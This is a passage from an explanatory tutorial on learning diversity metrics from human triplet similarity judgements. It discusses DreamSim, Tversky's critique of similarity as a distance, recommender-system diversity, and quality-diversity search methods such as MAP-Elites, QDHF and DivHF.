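| Two adjustments | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

After two adjustments the hinge loss has no further effect on this triplet, while the Bradley-Terry loss still pushes slightly.

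The two losses also handle disagreement between people differently. If seven people in ten pick the tea pun, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted chance is 0.7, which takes a gap of only 0.17 between the two distances. The hinge loss is lowest at a gap of 0.5, the full margin, and the same gap would also minimize it if all ten people agreed. An embedding trained with the hinge loss therefore reflects which option the majority chose, but not how large the majority was.

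### What order judgements can recover

Triplet judgements record only which of two distances is smaller. With few items, many different arrangements fit the same judgements. Three items on a line at positions 0, 1 and 3 give the same answers as three items at 0, 1 and 10, because in both cases the first two are the closest pair and the outer two are the farthest apart. Adding a fourth item at position 6 distinguishes the two arrangements. The item at 1 is closer to the third item than to the fourth if the third is at 3, but closer to the fourth if the third is at 10.

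Each new item adds more constraints of this kind. If the answers contain no errors and the items come to fill a region of space densely, the complete set of answers determines every relative distance. The whole arrangement can still shift, rotate, flip or change size, because none of these changes which distances are smaller.

Fifty nearly identical jokes and fifty wildly different ones could produce the same triplet answers, and so the same map, because the map's size is arbitrary. Triplet judgements can therefore show which jokes are more different, but not whether any two are different enough to count as two jokes. An equivalence classifier, which predicts whether people would treat two outputs as the same for practical purposes, requires asking people a different question.

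A thousand items give 498.5 million possible triplet questions, but most are redundant because the answers to some imply the answers to others. In theory, the minimum number of answers needed for $n$ items in $d$ dimensions is on the order of $dn \log n$, however the questions are chosen. Sorting items along a line takes about $n \log_2 n$ comparisons, and each further dimension adds a similar number, so a thousand items in two dimensions need about 20,000, up to a constant factor. Random questions are far less efficient for getting every comparison right, because they rarely include the ones that would settle the closest comparisons. If predicting most unseen answers is enough, the number of random questions needed grows at about the same rate as the minimum, even when people make mistakes.

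### DreamSim and the images people agree on

The best-known real example is *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023), a measure of how similar two images look, trained on human triplet judgements. Older measures compared pixels or small patches, so they missed similarities of pose, layout or content. Fu and colleagues used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 100,000 triplets. All three images in a triplet came from the same prompt, such as "An image of a [category]", so they showed the same kind of thing but differed in pose, viewpoint, colour or number of objects.

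Online workers then judged the triplets in ten rounds, and a triplet went on to the next round only if everyone so far had given the same answer. Some test triplets contained an exact copy of the reference. About a fifth of the workers failed at least one of these, and the researchers discarded everything those workers had submitted. The final dataset, NIGHTS, contains the 20,019 triplets with at least six unanimous votes, with an average of seven votes per triplet.

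Fu and colleagues wanted judgements that were instinctive and shared, so they also checked them with a task that left little time for thought. They flashed pairs of images for half a second each and asked people whether they were the same. Existing measures that predicted the triplet answers well also tended to predict the answers to this task.

DreamSim combines the embeddings of three large pretrained image models. Before training on human answers, it agreed with people on 90.8 per cent of the held-out triplets. Training with a hinge loss and a margin of 0.05 raised agreement to 96.2 per cent, while adjusting well under 1 per cent of each model's parameters. When people compared search results from five measures on a collection of artistic renderings, they preferred DreamSim's results 36.8 per cent of the time, against 28.7 per cent for the runner-up.

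The number of judgements is small compared with the theoretical minimum. NIGHTS has about 60,000 images for its 20,000 triplets, so a typical image appears in only one comparison, which is not enough to determine its position. The method works because the pretrained models supply most of the structure and the human judgements only correct it. THINGS, a dataset of judgements about everyday objects, is closer to the setting the theory assumes. According to Fu and colleagues, it has 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements on about 1,800 images, which is still less than half of 1 per cent of the possible sets of three.

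Four fifths of the original triplets dropped out, largely because people gave different answers, so the 96.2 per cent figure measures accuracy only where people agree. Training DreamSim on NIGHTS improved its agreement with people about low-level distortions such as blur, but reduced it on THINGS, where the judgements concern what kind of object an image shows. Someone who wants a varied set of animals might get a poor result from a measure that responds mainly to how pictures look.

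The distances inside a good image model may not reflect how similar two images look to people. The earlier paper *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings* (Roads and Love, 2020) fitted an embedding to human similarity judgements of photographs, and found that more complex models with better results on standard tasks did not match people's sense of similarity any better.

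Later researchers have used NIGHTS for both testing and training. *LipSim* (2023) presents a similarity measure with provable robustness, and *DiffSim* (2024) derives its measure from an image generator's internal features. *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) uses 1,000 NIGHTS triplets to teach a model to answer questions about images. The largest extension, from 2026, changes the original question for reasons psychologists identified long before.

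### Whether similarity behaves like a distance

An embedding assumes that human judgements of similarity behave like distances. Any distance must satisfy three rules: an item is at distance zero from itself, the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, and going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that human judgements do not reliably follow any of these rules.

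His evidence is strongest against symmetry. He showed 69 Israeli students 21 pairs of countries and asked which order they preferred in a statement that one country is similar to the other. For every pair, most students put the less prominent country first. For example, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and three chose the reverse. When other students rated similarity on a 20-point scale, the average was higher if the more prominent country came second. The effect also appeared in a task with no wording to interpret. When people saw two letters in quick succession, they mistook a simpler letter for a standard that contained it more often (17.1 per cent of the time) than they mistook the fuller letter for the simpler standard (12.4 per cent).

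Tversky's explanation replaces points in space with sets of features. In his *contrast model*, the similarity of $a$ to $b$ is

$$S(a, b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A)$$

where $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is. The first set contains the features that $a$ and $b$ share, the second those that only $a$ has, and the third those that only $b$ has. People focus on the subject of a comparison, so $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. Suppose that North Korea and China share features worth 5, that North Korea has others worth 2 and that China has others worth 8. With $\theta = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the similarity of North Korea to China is $5 - 1 - 1.6 = 2.4$, while that of China to North Korea is $5 - 4 - 0.4 = 0.6$.

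This asymmetry is a manageable problem for learned diversity. In the contrast model, it disappears when the question has no direction, as in "how similar are these two to each other?", because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are then equal. A triplet judgement has a direction because it asks which item is more similar to a reference. Asking for the odd one out or the most similar pair avoids this. Tversky himself thought symmetry was a useful approximation in many settings.

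Tversky challenged the triangle inequality, which says that the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C, with an example rather than an experiment. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because the two are close on the map, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar. He noted that judgements of order cannot readily refute the rule. This is because any ranking of dissimilarities can be written with numbers between 1 and 2, and any two such numbers add up to at least as much as a third. Rankings can still conflict with an embedding that has few dimensions. On a flat map, one point can be the nearest neighbour of at most five others, so if people judge ten different vehicles to each be most similar to a car, no flat map can represent those judgements.

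A direct test needs numerical ratings and a rule for converting them into distances. Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, used a standard law from psychology under which similarity falls exponentially with distance. The triangle inequality then becomes

$$\mathrm{Sim}(A, C) \geq \mathrm{Sim}(A, B) \times \mathrm{Sim}(B, C)$$

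They had people rate the similarity of pairs from 1 to 9 and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. If Jamaica and Cuba get a 7, and Cuba and Russia also get a 7, each similarity is 0.75. Under the rule, the similarity of Jamaica and Russia must be at least the product of the two, 0.56, which means a rating of 6 or more. For this triplet, 41 per cent of participants broke the rule, compared with 25 per cent expected from random ratings. Violations were significantly more common than random ratings would produce in 4 of 19 sets of countries and 10 of 21 sets of other things, such as razor, knife and fork.

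This shows that violations happen but not that they are common, because Yearsley and colleagues picked triplets that seemed likely to produce them. The result also depends on how similarity ratings are converted to distances. If similarity fell exponentially with the square of distance rather than with distance itself, as some psychologists have proposed for easily confused items, a rating of 4 for Jamaica and Russia would satisfy the rule. Yearsley and colleagues argue that the unsquared form suits items as distinct as theirs.

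Tversky's third objection was that similarity depends on what else is present. He asked students which of three countries was most similar to Austria. Each percentage is out of the 35 students in a group.

| Third option | Sweden | Hungary | Third option's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49 | 36 | 15 |
| Norway | 14 | 60 | 26 |

Tversky argued that when the list of countries includes Poland, people group Hungary with Poland and Austria with Sweden, which makes the features Austria shares with Sweden more important. When Norway replaces Poland, they group Austria with Hungary.

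A simpler explanation for much of this is that Norway resembles Sweden, so it may take votes that would otherwise have gone to Sweden, just as Poland may take votes from Hungary. Counting Norway's votes as Sweden's and Poland's as Hungary's gives Sweden 49 per cent in one group and 40 per cent in the other. This reduces the fall from 35 points to 9, or about three students. The Austrian example was also unusually strong, since the average shift over all 20 sets was only 9 points before any such correction.

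Replications support the doubt. *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle* (Evers and Lakens, 2014) repeated the studies and found an average effect of 4.75 per cent, but after removing a confounding factor, the effect fell to 0.41 per cent and was not statistically significant. FORRT's *Features of similarity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

There is stronger evidence that similarity judgements depend on context. *Similarity in Context* describes experiments in which people reliably judged a target more similar to A than to B, more similar to B than to C, and more similar to C than to A. No distance can satisfy all three answers, which are the kind that triplet judgements collect. People probably answer this way because each comparison draws their attention to different properties.

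Tversky also found that "more similar" and "more different" are not always opposites. When he asked students which of two pairs of countries was more similar, 67 per cent chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. When he asked another group which pair was more different, 70 per cent also chose the two Germanies. People knew more about the Germanies, so they could think of more features that the two shared and more that distinguished them. For most material the two questions give opposite answers, with a correlation of −0.98 in one of his studies. But a method that combines people's choices of the most similar and most different pairs into one ranking could rank pairs wrongly when people know some items much better than others.

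### Asking about one aspect at a time

One reply keeps the idea of distance but lets context change the weight of each dimension. Cuba is then close to Jamaica when location has most of the weight, and close to Russia when politics does. Yearsley and colleagues object that a model with free weights can fit almost any result after the fact, unless something independent determines the weights in advance. In *Respects for similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) discuss a broader form of this criticism, that two things have no single degree of similarity because the weights shift with the task.

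Naming an aspect in the question fixes the weights in advance. When asked only about location, people will put Cuba near Jamaica and far from Russia, and the triangle inequality holds. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) applied this to images. They showed people about 24,000 sets of three generated images and asked which image was the odd one out in colour, pose, lighting, background and many other aspects, as well as overall. Five people judged each combination of images and aspect, giving just over a million votes.

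The researchers then trained a vision-language model, TPIPS, that takes two images and a written aspect and returns a similarity. For any three images, the similarity of two of them determines the predicted chance that the third is the odd one out:

$$P(k \text{ is odd}) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{s_{12}/\tau} + e^{s_{13}/\tau} + e^{s_{23}/\tau}}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the other two images. A smaller $\tau$ makes the prediction sharper, as a larger $\lambda$ does. In a video of a camera moving round a teacup, the overall similarity to the first frame changes with the camera angle and the sunlight. The similarity for "number of cups" hardly changes, while the similarity for "cup handle position" changes a lot.

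On held-out images, DreamSim's answer matched a randomly chosen person's answer 50.5 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. DreamSim gives the same answer whichever aspect the question is about. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best general-purpose model tested, reached 58.4 per cent, and TPIPS reached 64.7 per cent. Two randomly drawn human answers to the same question matched 67.5 per cent of the time.

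A model can agree with people's answers more often than people agree with each other. If four people in five choose one image and the fifth chooses another, two random answers match 68 per cent of the time, but a model that always picks the majority's image agrees with 80 per cent of the answers. TPIPS could therefore improve by more than the 2.8 points that separate it from human agreement. The gap was 10 points on the outputs of 17 image-processing and image-generating systems that were not used in its training. TPIPS also mixes up aspects of similarity. When asked to compare the number of objects, it rated a pair of ducks as more similar to another pair of ducks than to pairs of other things.

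Asking about named aspects requires a list of them, but people can often recognise a difference that they could not have listed. Wang and colleagues had language and vision-language models propose the aspects, and removed an aspect for a given set of images if at least three of the five people answered "can't tell". People could therefore reject a proposed aspect but not add one that the models had missed.

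### From pairs to whole lists

Even perfect distances between pairs do not settle how varied a whole set is. The usual formula, *intra-list diversity*, averages the distance over all pairs:

$$D(L) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} d(i, j)$$

A list of eight films might contain four copies of one film and four of another, with the two films at distance 1. Of the 28 pairs, 16 contain different films, so the list scores 16/28, or 0.57. A list of eight different films, each at distance 0.5 from all the others, scores 0.50. The formula scores the list with two films higher, although few viewers would prefer it.

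Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska (2024), in *User Perceptions of Diversity in Recommender Systems*, tested whether people see the diversity that such formulas measure. Their 216 participants picked some films or books they liked, and software built each of them lists of eight recommendations that balanced predicted relevance against one of three diversity metrics. One metric averaged distances between other users' rating patterns, and another averaged distances between plot summaries. The third measured how well the list as a whole covered many genres without repeating them.

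When participants saw one list of each kind side by side, with the same modest emphasis on diversity, 101 chose the genre-based list as the most diverse, 72 the plot-based one and 43 the ratings-based one. People seem to think of variety more in terms of genre than of who likes what. But the genre metric was the worst at showing how much diversity people would see. When participants placed three lists with different amounts of added diversity on a scale, the gaps between their placements correlated with the true gaps at 0.21 for the genre metric, 0.36 for ratings and 0.32 for plots.

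Across all three metrics, participants ordered two lists as the software intended 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Dokoupil and colleagues then computed six diversity metrics for every list and added low relevance as a seventh predictor, because people tended to see less relevant lists as more diverse. A majority vote of the seven correctly predicted participants' judgements 61 per cent of the time. Even when all seven made the same prediction, it was wrong in 28 per cent of cases.

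None of these metrics came from human judgements of similarity, so the study doesn't show that a learned embedding would do as badly. Better distances might close part of the gap, but not the part that comes from averaging over pairs or from people confusing variety with irrelevance. To learn those effects, a researcher would have to ask people about whole lists, and each answer would take more reading but still yield only one comparison.

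### Disagreement and answers without a settled view

Participants in Dokoupil and colleagues' study disagreed partly about what "diverse" means. When asked what diverse recommendations meant to them, 59 per cent chose a selection of very different items, which is diversity in the usual technical sense. Another 33 per cent chose items very different from what they had already watched or read, which is closer to novelty. The two groups could therefore judge the same lists differently even if both answered carefully and consistently.

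*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on human feedback in general, distinguishes this problem from two others that produce similar data. People may have no view and answer because someone asked. Survey researchers have known this since the 1960s, when Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political questions at different times. People may also form a view on the spot from whatever stands out, so their answers shift with the wording or the order of the options.

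A split vote on a triplet could have any of these causes. Suppose the reference is a red circle and the choices are a red square and a blue circle. The vote is 50 to 50 if half of the people go by colour and half by shape, but also if everyone guesses. Either way, the Bradley-Terry loss places the two items at equal distances from the reference, which fits people who are guessing but not people who go by colour or by shape.

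Repeating the question a week later separates people with a settled view, who will give the same answer, from people who guessed, who often won't. Swapping the positions of the two options exposes answers that depend on the layout. Neither check detects differences in how people understand the question, since someone who always takes "similar" to mean "similar in colour" will answer consistently. To deal with this, researchers have to ask people what they meant or name the aspect in the question.

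Inconsistent annotators can have a large effect on results. In two existing datasets of human feedback, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency systematically leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Those ratings were value-laden, and Ghafouri and colleagues expect people to have more stable views when they compare concrete outputs that clearly differ. People can probably judge similarity between pictures more consistently than harm. But the triplets that matter most for refining an embedding are close calls, where people are most likely to guess.

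NIGHTS and TPIPS handle disagreement in opposite ways. Fu and colleagues kept only unanimous triplets, which removes most guesses but also every case where people hold settled but different views. Wang and colleagues excluded "can't tell" answers but trained on the full distribution of the remaining votes, so a three-to-two split is preserved. This keeps more information about people, but also more of their errors. The method still produces one measure for everyone, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators do not represent all viewers.

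### Variety that matters socially

For some uses, any visible difference is enough, but in everyday speech "diversity" often means something narrower. An image search for "doctor" could return photographs that differ in lighting, angle, background and equipment but show only white men. That set might well score as varied on a general measure of visual similarity.

In *Learning to Diversify from Human Judgments*, Denton, Beutel and colleagues (2020) use "diversity" only for variety along the social lines that shape who has power and privilege. The common way to increase it is to label the people in each image by race or gender and then balance the numbers. Denton and colleagues object that labels assigned by strangers or software are often wrong, reduce complicated identities to a single category, and can themselves do harm, particularly labels for gender.

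One proposed method is to ask raters about themselves, so that nobody has to assign a category to the people in the pictures. Each rater selects some images that represent an aspect of their own identity well and others that represent it badly. A triplet loss places the good representations close together and pushes the bad ones away from them. A *determinantal point process*, a probability model that favours sets whose members are spread out, then selects images from across the resulting space. The distances depend on what raters recognise as representing them, so two photographs that look quite different can end up close together.

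The proposal came without experimental results, and Denton and colleagues list several obstacles. The embedding will still encode visual signs of social categories, even if nobody names the categories, so it could be reductive too. The method also depends on who the raters are much more than DreamSim does. A group that is missing from the pool has no influence on the embedding, and crowdsourcing platforms offer few ways to choose raters by identity. Someone also has to decide which people make up a diverse pool and how well represented each of them needs to feel, and similarity judgements cannot settle either question.

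## Searching for varied solutions with a learned diversity metric

A learned distance measures how different two images or two robot gaits are, but finding new solutions that are both good and far apart requires a search. Maximising average reward isn't enough, because it doesn't reward variety. *Quality-diversity search* keeps a collection of solutions and looks for the best one of each of many kinds. People usually define these kinds by hand, but in October 2023 two research groups posted methods for learning them from judgements of similarity.

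### How MAP-Elites fills an archive

Both groups used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune describe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The user chooses a measure of performance and a few dimensions along which solutions should vary. For robot designs, performance could be speed and the dimensions could be height and weight. Dividing each dimension into intervals gives a grid of cells, one of which might hold tall, light robots. The search then works as follows:

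1. The program generates random designs and tests each one for speed, height and weight. Each design goes into the cell that matches its height and weight, and if several belong in the same cell, only the fastest stays.
2. The program picks an occupied cell at random and makes a randomly altered copy of the design in it, sometimes mixing in parts of a second design.
3. It tests the new design, which enters its cell if the cell is empty or if it is faster than the current occupant.
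4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the computing budget runs out.

The stored designs are called the *archive*. Suppose it has four cells. The tall, light robot has a speed of 10, the short, light one 8 and the tall, heavy one 3, and the cell for short, heavy robots is empty. Robots compete only within their cell, so a new tall, light robot with a speed of 9 is rejected, although it is faster than two of the three robots in the archive. A short, heavy robot with a speed of 1 is added because its cell is empty.

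Two numbers summarise an archive. *Coverage* is the share of cells that hold a solution, which here rises from three quarters to one. The *QD score* is the total performance of all stored solutions, which rises from 21 to 22. If $J(x)$ is the performance of solution $x$, $M(x)$ its position on the grid and $C_1, \dots, C_s$ the cells, the highest possible QD score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{s} \; \max_{x:\, M(x) \in C_i} J(x)$$

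An empty cell counts as zero, so the score rises when the search finds a new kind of solution or improves one it already has. Performance values must not be negative, because filling an empty cell with a negative value would lower the score.

The slow robots also help the search, because an altered copy of a design in one cell often belongs in another. A fast, light robot may descend from a slow, heavy one that a search for speed alone would have discarded. Mouret and Clune's early experiments suggest that, for this reason, MAP-Elites often finds a better solution than algorithms that search only for the single best one. Some cells stay empty, either because no possible robot has that height and weight or because the search never finds one.

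### Who chooses the dimensions

Playing styles in a strategy game are harder to measure than height and weight, and even a measurable dimension can leave out variety that people want. Grillotti and Cully (2021), in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, give the example of a robot that pushes an object. If the dimensions are the coordinates of the object's final position, the search collects many final positions but not necessarily different routes to them. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) still describes choosing the dimensions, the performance measure and the test of success as the main difficulty, and says it requires an expert.

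Letting users steer the search only partly solves this. In the design tool from *From Metrics to Meaning* (2024), a designer can explore a MAP-Elites archive by speed, wheels or geometry, but not by features that the developers didn't build in.

Grillotti and Cully's algorithm, AURORA, learns its dimensions without human choices. It records raw sensor data from each robot, such as camera pictures or the full path of an object, and trains a network to compress the data into a few numbers from which it can approximately reconstruct the original. Those numbers are the dimensions. AURORA retrains the network as the archive grows, for example after 10, 30, 60, 100 and 150 rounds of search, and recalculates the position of every stored solution each time. On three simulated robot tasks, it did about as well as searches with hand-made dimensions and also found kinds of variety that those dimensions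 did not measure.

*Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) likewise found that replacing predefined dimensions with ones learned by AURORA reduced performance very little. *AutoQD* (2025) also avoids both hand-made dimensions and human feedback, by comparing policies according to how often they visit different states and take different actions.

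The compression networks in these methods keep whatever varies most in the data, which may not be what people care about. If the lighting changed between trials, a network trained on camera pictures could use one of its few numbers to encode brightness. *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022) therefore adds a way to favour behaviours relevant to a later task, but someone has to specify the task. People's similarity judgements could show which differences matter without anyone having to name the dimensions.

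### Learning the map during the search

Quality Diversity through Human Feedback (QDHF), the method of Ding and colleagues, learns the map in two steps. A fixed feature extractor $f$ first turns each solution into a list of numbers. A learned matrix $W$ then reduces that list to two coordinates:

$$z = W f(x)$$

Triplet judgements train $W$ through the hinge loss, and the coordinates $z$ determine the solution's cell in the grid. An embedding used only to measure similarity can have hundreds of dimensions, but a grid can't, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 50 intervals per dimension, two dimensions give 2,500 cells and ten give almost $10^{17}$.

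People give feedback in four equal rounds, at the start of the search and after 10, 25 and 50 per cent of it. In each round, they judge triplets of solutions from the current archive. Updating $W$ with their answers gives every solution new coordinates, and the search continues with those coordinates.

Spreading feedback across the search matters because random early solutions look little like later ones. Early in a search for ways of walking, most robots fall over, so people can only compare falls. They might judge a forward fall to be very different from a backward one. Later the robots walk, and the important differences are in how they use their legs, which the early comparisons didn't cover. A map learned from falls could put every gait into a few cells, and the search would keep only the fastest gait in each. Collecting new comparisons during RLHF solves a similar problem, but an outdated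 reward model gives new outputs inaccurate quality scores, whereas an outdated diversity metric causes the search to discard new solutions as duplicates.

Redrawing the map can also discard solutions, because two that had separate cells may now share one, and then the worse one disappears. QDHF makes its last update halfway through the search, so the second half runs on a fixed map.

### What QDHF found in the arm and the maze

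Ding and colleagues first tested QDHF on two simulated tasks where the true diversity metric was known. In one, a robot arm with ten joints, moving in a plane, had to reach as many positions as possible while keeping its joint angles similar. In the other, a small wheeled robot had to reach different parts of a maze. The true metric was the final position of the arm's tip or of the wheeled robot. A program answered the triplet questions in place of people by calculating which of two positions was closer to a third. It answered 1,000 questions for the arm and 200 for the maze.

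To compare methods, the researchers re-sorted solutions into a grid based on their true positions and calculated the grid's QD score on a scale from 0 to 100. They did this once for all the solutions a search had found and once for those left in its own archive at the end.

| Source of the diversity metric | Arm: all found | Arm: final archive | Maze: all found | Maze: final archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
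| AURORA (best of four versions) | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |
| All feedback before the search | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| QDHF | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| True positions | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

On the arm, QDHF explored almost as well as a search that used the true metric. The final archive scored 56.4 when QDHF relearned the map during the search, but only 31.8 when the same number of answers was collected beforehand.

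The maze results are weaker than Ding and colleagues' summary suggests. They write that QDHF "closely matches" search with the true metric, which is correct if all the solutions it found are counted (42.0 against 42.7). But its final archive scored only 22.5, about half the true metric's score and no better than AURORA's. The search reached most of the maze and then lost many of the solutions, presumably because the learned map put different positions into the same cell. The final archive matters more to someone who needs a learned metric, because they have no true metric to sort everything the search found.

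The tasks were also easier than learning diversity from scratch. If the arm's segments have lengths $\ell_k$ and its joints have angles $\theta_k$, the tip is at

$$h_x = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \ell_k \cos(\theta_1 + \dots + \theta_k), \qquad h_y = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \ell_k \sin(\theta_1 + \dots + \theta_k)$$

The extractor gave QDHF exactly these ten cosines and ten sines, so the true metric was a weighted sum of its features. In the maze, the features were the robot's coordinates at every step, and the true metric was the final pair of coordinates. QDHF only had to learn the right combination from the simulated answers. AURORA had the same features but no information about which combination mattered, so the comparison shows that similarity judgements can supply that information, but not that a thousand answers would be enough when the features don't already contain what people care about.

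Ding and colleagues also reversed some of the simulated answers at random. With 5 per cent reversed, the arm's final archive barely changed, at 55.6. It fell to 44.5 with 10 per cent reversed and to 35.4 with 20 per cent, still above the 31.8 for error-free answers collected in advance. Real mistakes are probably more harmful than random ones, because people make most of them on close comparisons and may share the same biases.

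### Images that people found more varied

The third test of QDHF, on images, had no known answer. The search varied the random noise from which Stable Diffusion starts, to find different pictures for the same prompt. Performance was the CLIP score, a model's estimate of how well a picture matches its prompt. The map had 400 cells, and the features also came from CLIP.

For each prompt, QDHF used 10,000 triplet judgements from DreamSim, the image-similarity measure trained on human answers. As a baseline, Ding and colleagues generated 2,000 pictures from random noise, as many as QDHF did, and kept the 400 with the highest CLIP scores. Over 100 simple prompts, the average DreamSim distance between two pictures was 0.517 for QDHF and 0.405 for the baseline, and QDHF's CLIP scores were slightly higher. A second baseline that deliberately spread out the starting noise had an average distance of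 0.412.

These distances are weak evidence that people would see more variety, because DreamSim both supplied the judgements and measured the result. A search guided by DreamSim would score well even if it exploited DreamSim's mistakes. For the prompt "an image of urban downtown", QDHF produced day and night scenes, but the variety was not apparent, and Ding and colleagues suspect that DreamSim generalises poorly to cityscapes.

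The user study is better evidence because it didn't rely on DreamSim. For each prompt, 50 online workers compared two unlabelled grids of 16 pictures. They found the QDHF grid more diverse in 66.7 per cent of evaluations and the baseline grid more diverse in 24.8 per cent. They preferred the QDHF grid in 58.4 per cent and the baseline grid in 31.9 per cent. In the remaining evaluations, they couldn't decide.

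The design of the study favoured QDHF somewhat. The baseline grid showed the pictures with the highest CLIP scores, while the QDHF grid showed pictures sampled evenly across its map, so some of the visible variety may come from how the researchers chose the pictures. The workers earned one cent per evaluation, which gave them little reason to study 32 pictures carefully. The study also compared QDHF only with the baseline that ignored variety, so it can't show whether human similarity judgements work better than an automatic measure such as AURORA's. It does show that people noticed the extra variety and usually liked it.

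Workers did not always prefer the more diverse pictures. For "a photo of an astronaut riding a horse on mars", most found the QDHF pictures more diverse, but more than half preferred the baseline's. Ding and colleagues report that people sometimes want pictures that stay focused on the content of the prompt. A diversity metric can't determine how much variety a request calls for, so someone has to ask people that separately.

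Variety had a practical benefit for prompts that combine two objects. When prompted for a brown car and a red clock, Stable Diffusion often makes the car red too. Workers who compared two grids of nine pictures chose QDHF's as the more accurate match for such prompts 52.8 per cent of the time, and the baseline's 40.6 per cent. A search that tries more arrangements is more likely to produce a correct one, even if the CLIP score can't reliably identify it.

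### DivHF and the value of an accurate metric

In Diversity from Human Feedback (DivHF), the method of Wang and colleagues, people see three items and pick the most similar pair and the most different pair. DivHF learns from the robot's whole recorded movement instead of ready-made features. An LSTM, a neural network for sequences, processes the recording forwards and backwards, and a smaller network turns the result into a few coordinates. The Bradley-Terry loss trains both networks to place the most similar pair closer together than the most different pair. The loss doesn't use the remaining pair.

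Wang and colleagues tested DivHF on four simulated robots: a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, a walker, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. They wanted to collect gaits that use the feet differently, so that a robot with a damaged leg could switch to a gait that relies less on that leg. The true metric was the share of time that each foot touches the ground. A program with access to this metric again took the place of people, and it answered questions about 25,000 triples without error. It gave all its answers before the search began, so DivHF didn't relearn its metric during the search.

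The first number in each table cell is the percentage of new triples for which a metric ranked all three pairs correctly. Guessing among the six possible rankings would get 17 per cent. The second number is the QD score of a search with that metric, as a percentage of the score with the true metric. The autoencoder is a compression network like AURORA's, trained without answers. The simplest version of DivHF has a plainer network and a loss that subtracts one similarity from the other. The hinge-loss version keeps DivHF's network but uses QDHF's loss.

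| Robot | Autoencoder | Simplest DivHF | DivHF with hinge loss | Full DivHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17 / 29 | 35 / 54 | 36 / 31 | 56 / 33 |
| Walker | 25 / 30 | 50 / 32 | 56 / 53 | 66 / 50 |
| Ant | 37 / 3 | 45 / 8 | 61 / 33 | 72 / 35 |
| Humanoid | 25 / 40 | 29 / 43 | 31 / 29 | 31 / 48 |

Similarity judgements clearly helped. The full method beat the autoencoder on every robot, in both accuracy and search, and on the ant its QD score was more than ten times as high. But after 25,000 error-free answers, it reached only a third to a half of the score achieved with the true metric. The comparison with the hinge loss is weak evidence about QDHF as a whole, because it leaves out QDHF's repeated rounds of feedback.

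The most surprising results were on HalfCheetah, where the full method ranked 56 per cent of triples correctly and the simplest version only 35 per cent, but the search scored 1,368,209 with the simplest version and 852,532 with the full method. Wang and colleagues tested six learned metrics on each robot, including two partial versions of DivHF that are not in the table. The rank correlation between the metrics' accuracy and their QD score was 0.89 on the ant but only 0.09 on HalfCheetah. Ding and colleagues had found that QDHF's search improved with its accuracy on held-out judgements, and suggested using that accuracy to tell whether there was enough feedback, but the HalfCheetah results show that this check can mislead.

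A more accurate metric can lead to a worse search for several reasons. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on recordings collected before the search, but the search depends on how the metric sorts gaits discovered later. A metric can also rank differences correctly but crowd most good gaits into a few cells of the grid. DivHF may add to this problem by using cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two lists of coordinates. Training therefore treats the points (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9) as identical, although they can fall into different cells.

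Experiments with mazes in *Quality Diversity* (2016) suggest another reason. The variety people want doesn't always help a search find good solutions. In a maze, a robot that keeps reaching new positions will eventually find the exit, but collecting robots with different numbers of legs doesn't in itself lead to better walking. The paper proposes searching with two metrics at once, one that people care about and one that helps the search. This can't be the whole explanation for HalfCheetah, since the true metric scored almost twice as high as the best learned one. But a wrong metric might happen to favour variety that leads to faster gaits.

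DivHF also needs a lot of feedback. If each question took ten seconds, 25,000 answers would take one person about 70 hours. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was poor with too few answers, and they list the number needed as a limitation. Doubling the number of coordinates made the metric more accurate, but a map with more dimensions is harder for people to understand and for the algorithm to fill.

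### Using varied policies to ask better questions

Variety can also improve the feedback. In ordinary RLHF, a policy that has nearly settled on one way of behaving produces clips that look alike, so people have little basis for choosing between them and their answers add little information. People may also never see a better alternative. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) addresses this by training three policies on one reward model and asking for comparisons between them.

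The first policy, called the anchor, only maximises the learned reward. The other two get an additional reward for being recognisable. A *discriminator*, a network that sees a state such as a robot's position, guesses which policy produced it. If $q(i \mid s)$ is the probability it gives to policy $i$ in state $s$, that policy's reward for action $a$ is

$$r(s, a) + \lambda \log q(i \mid s)$$

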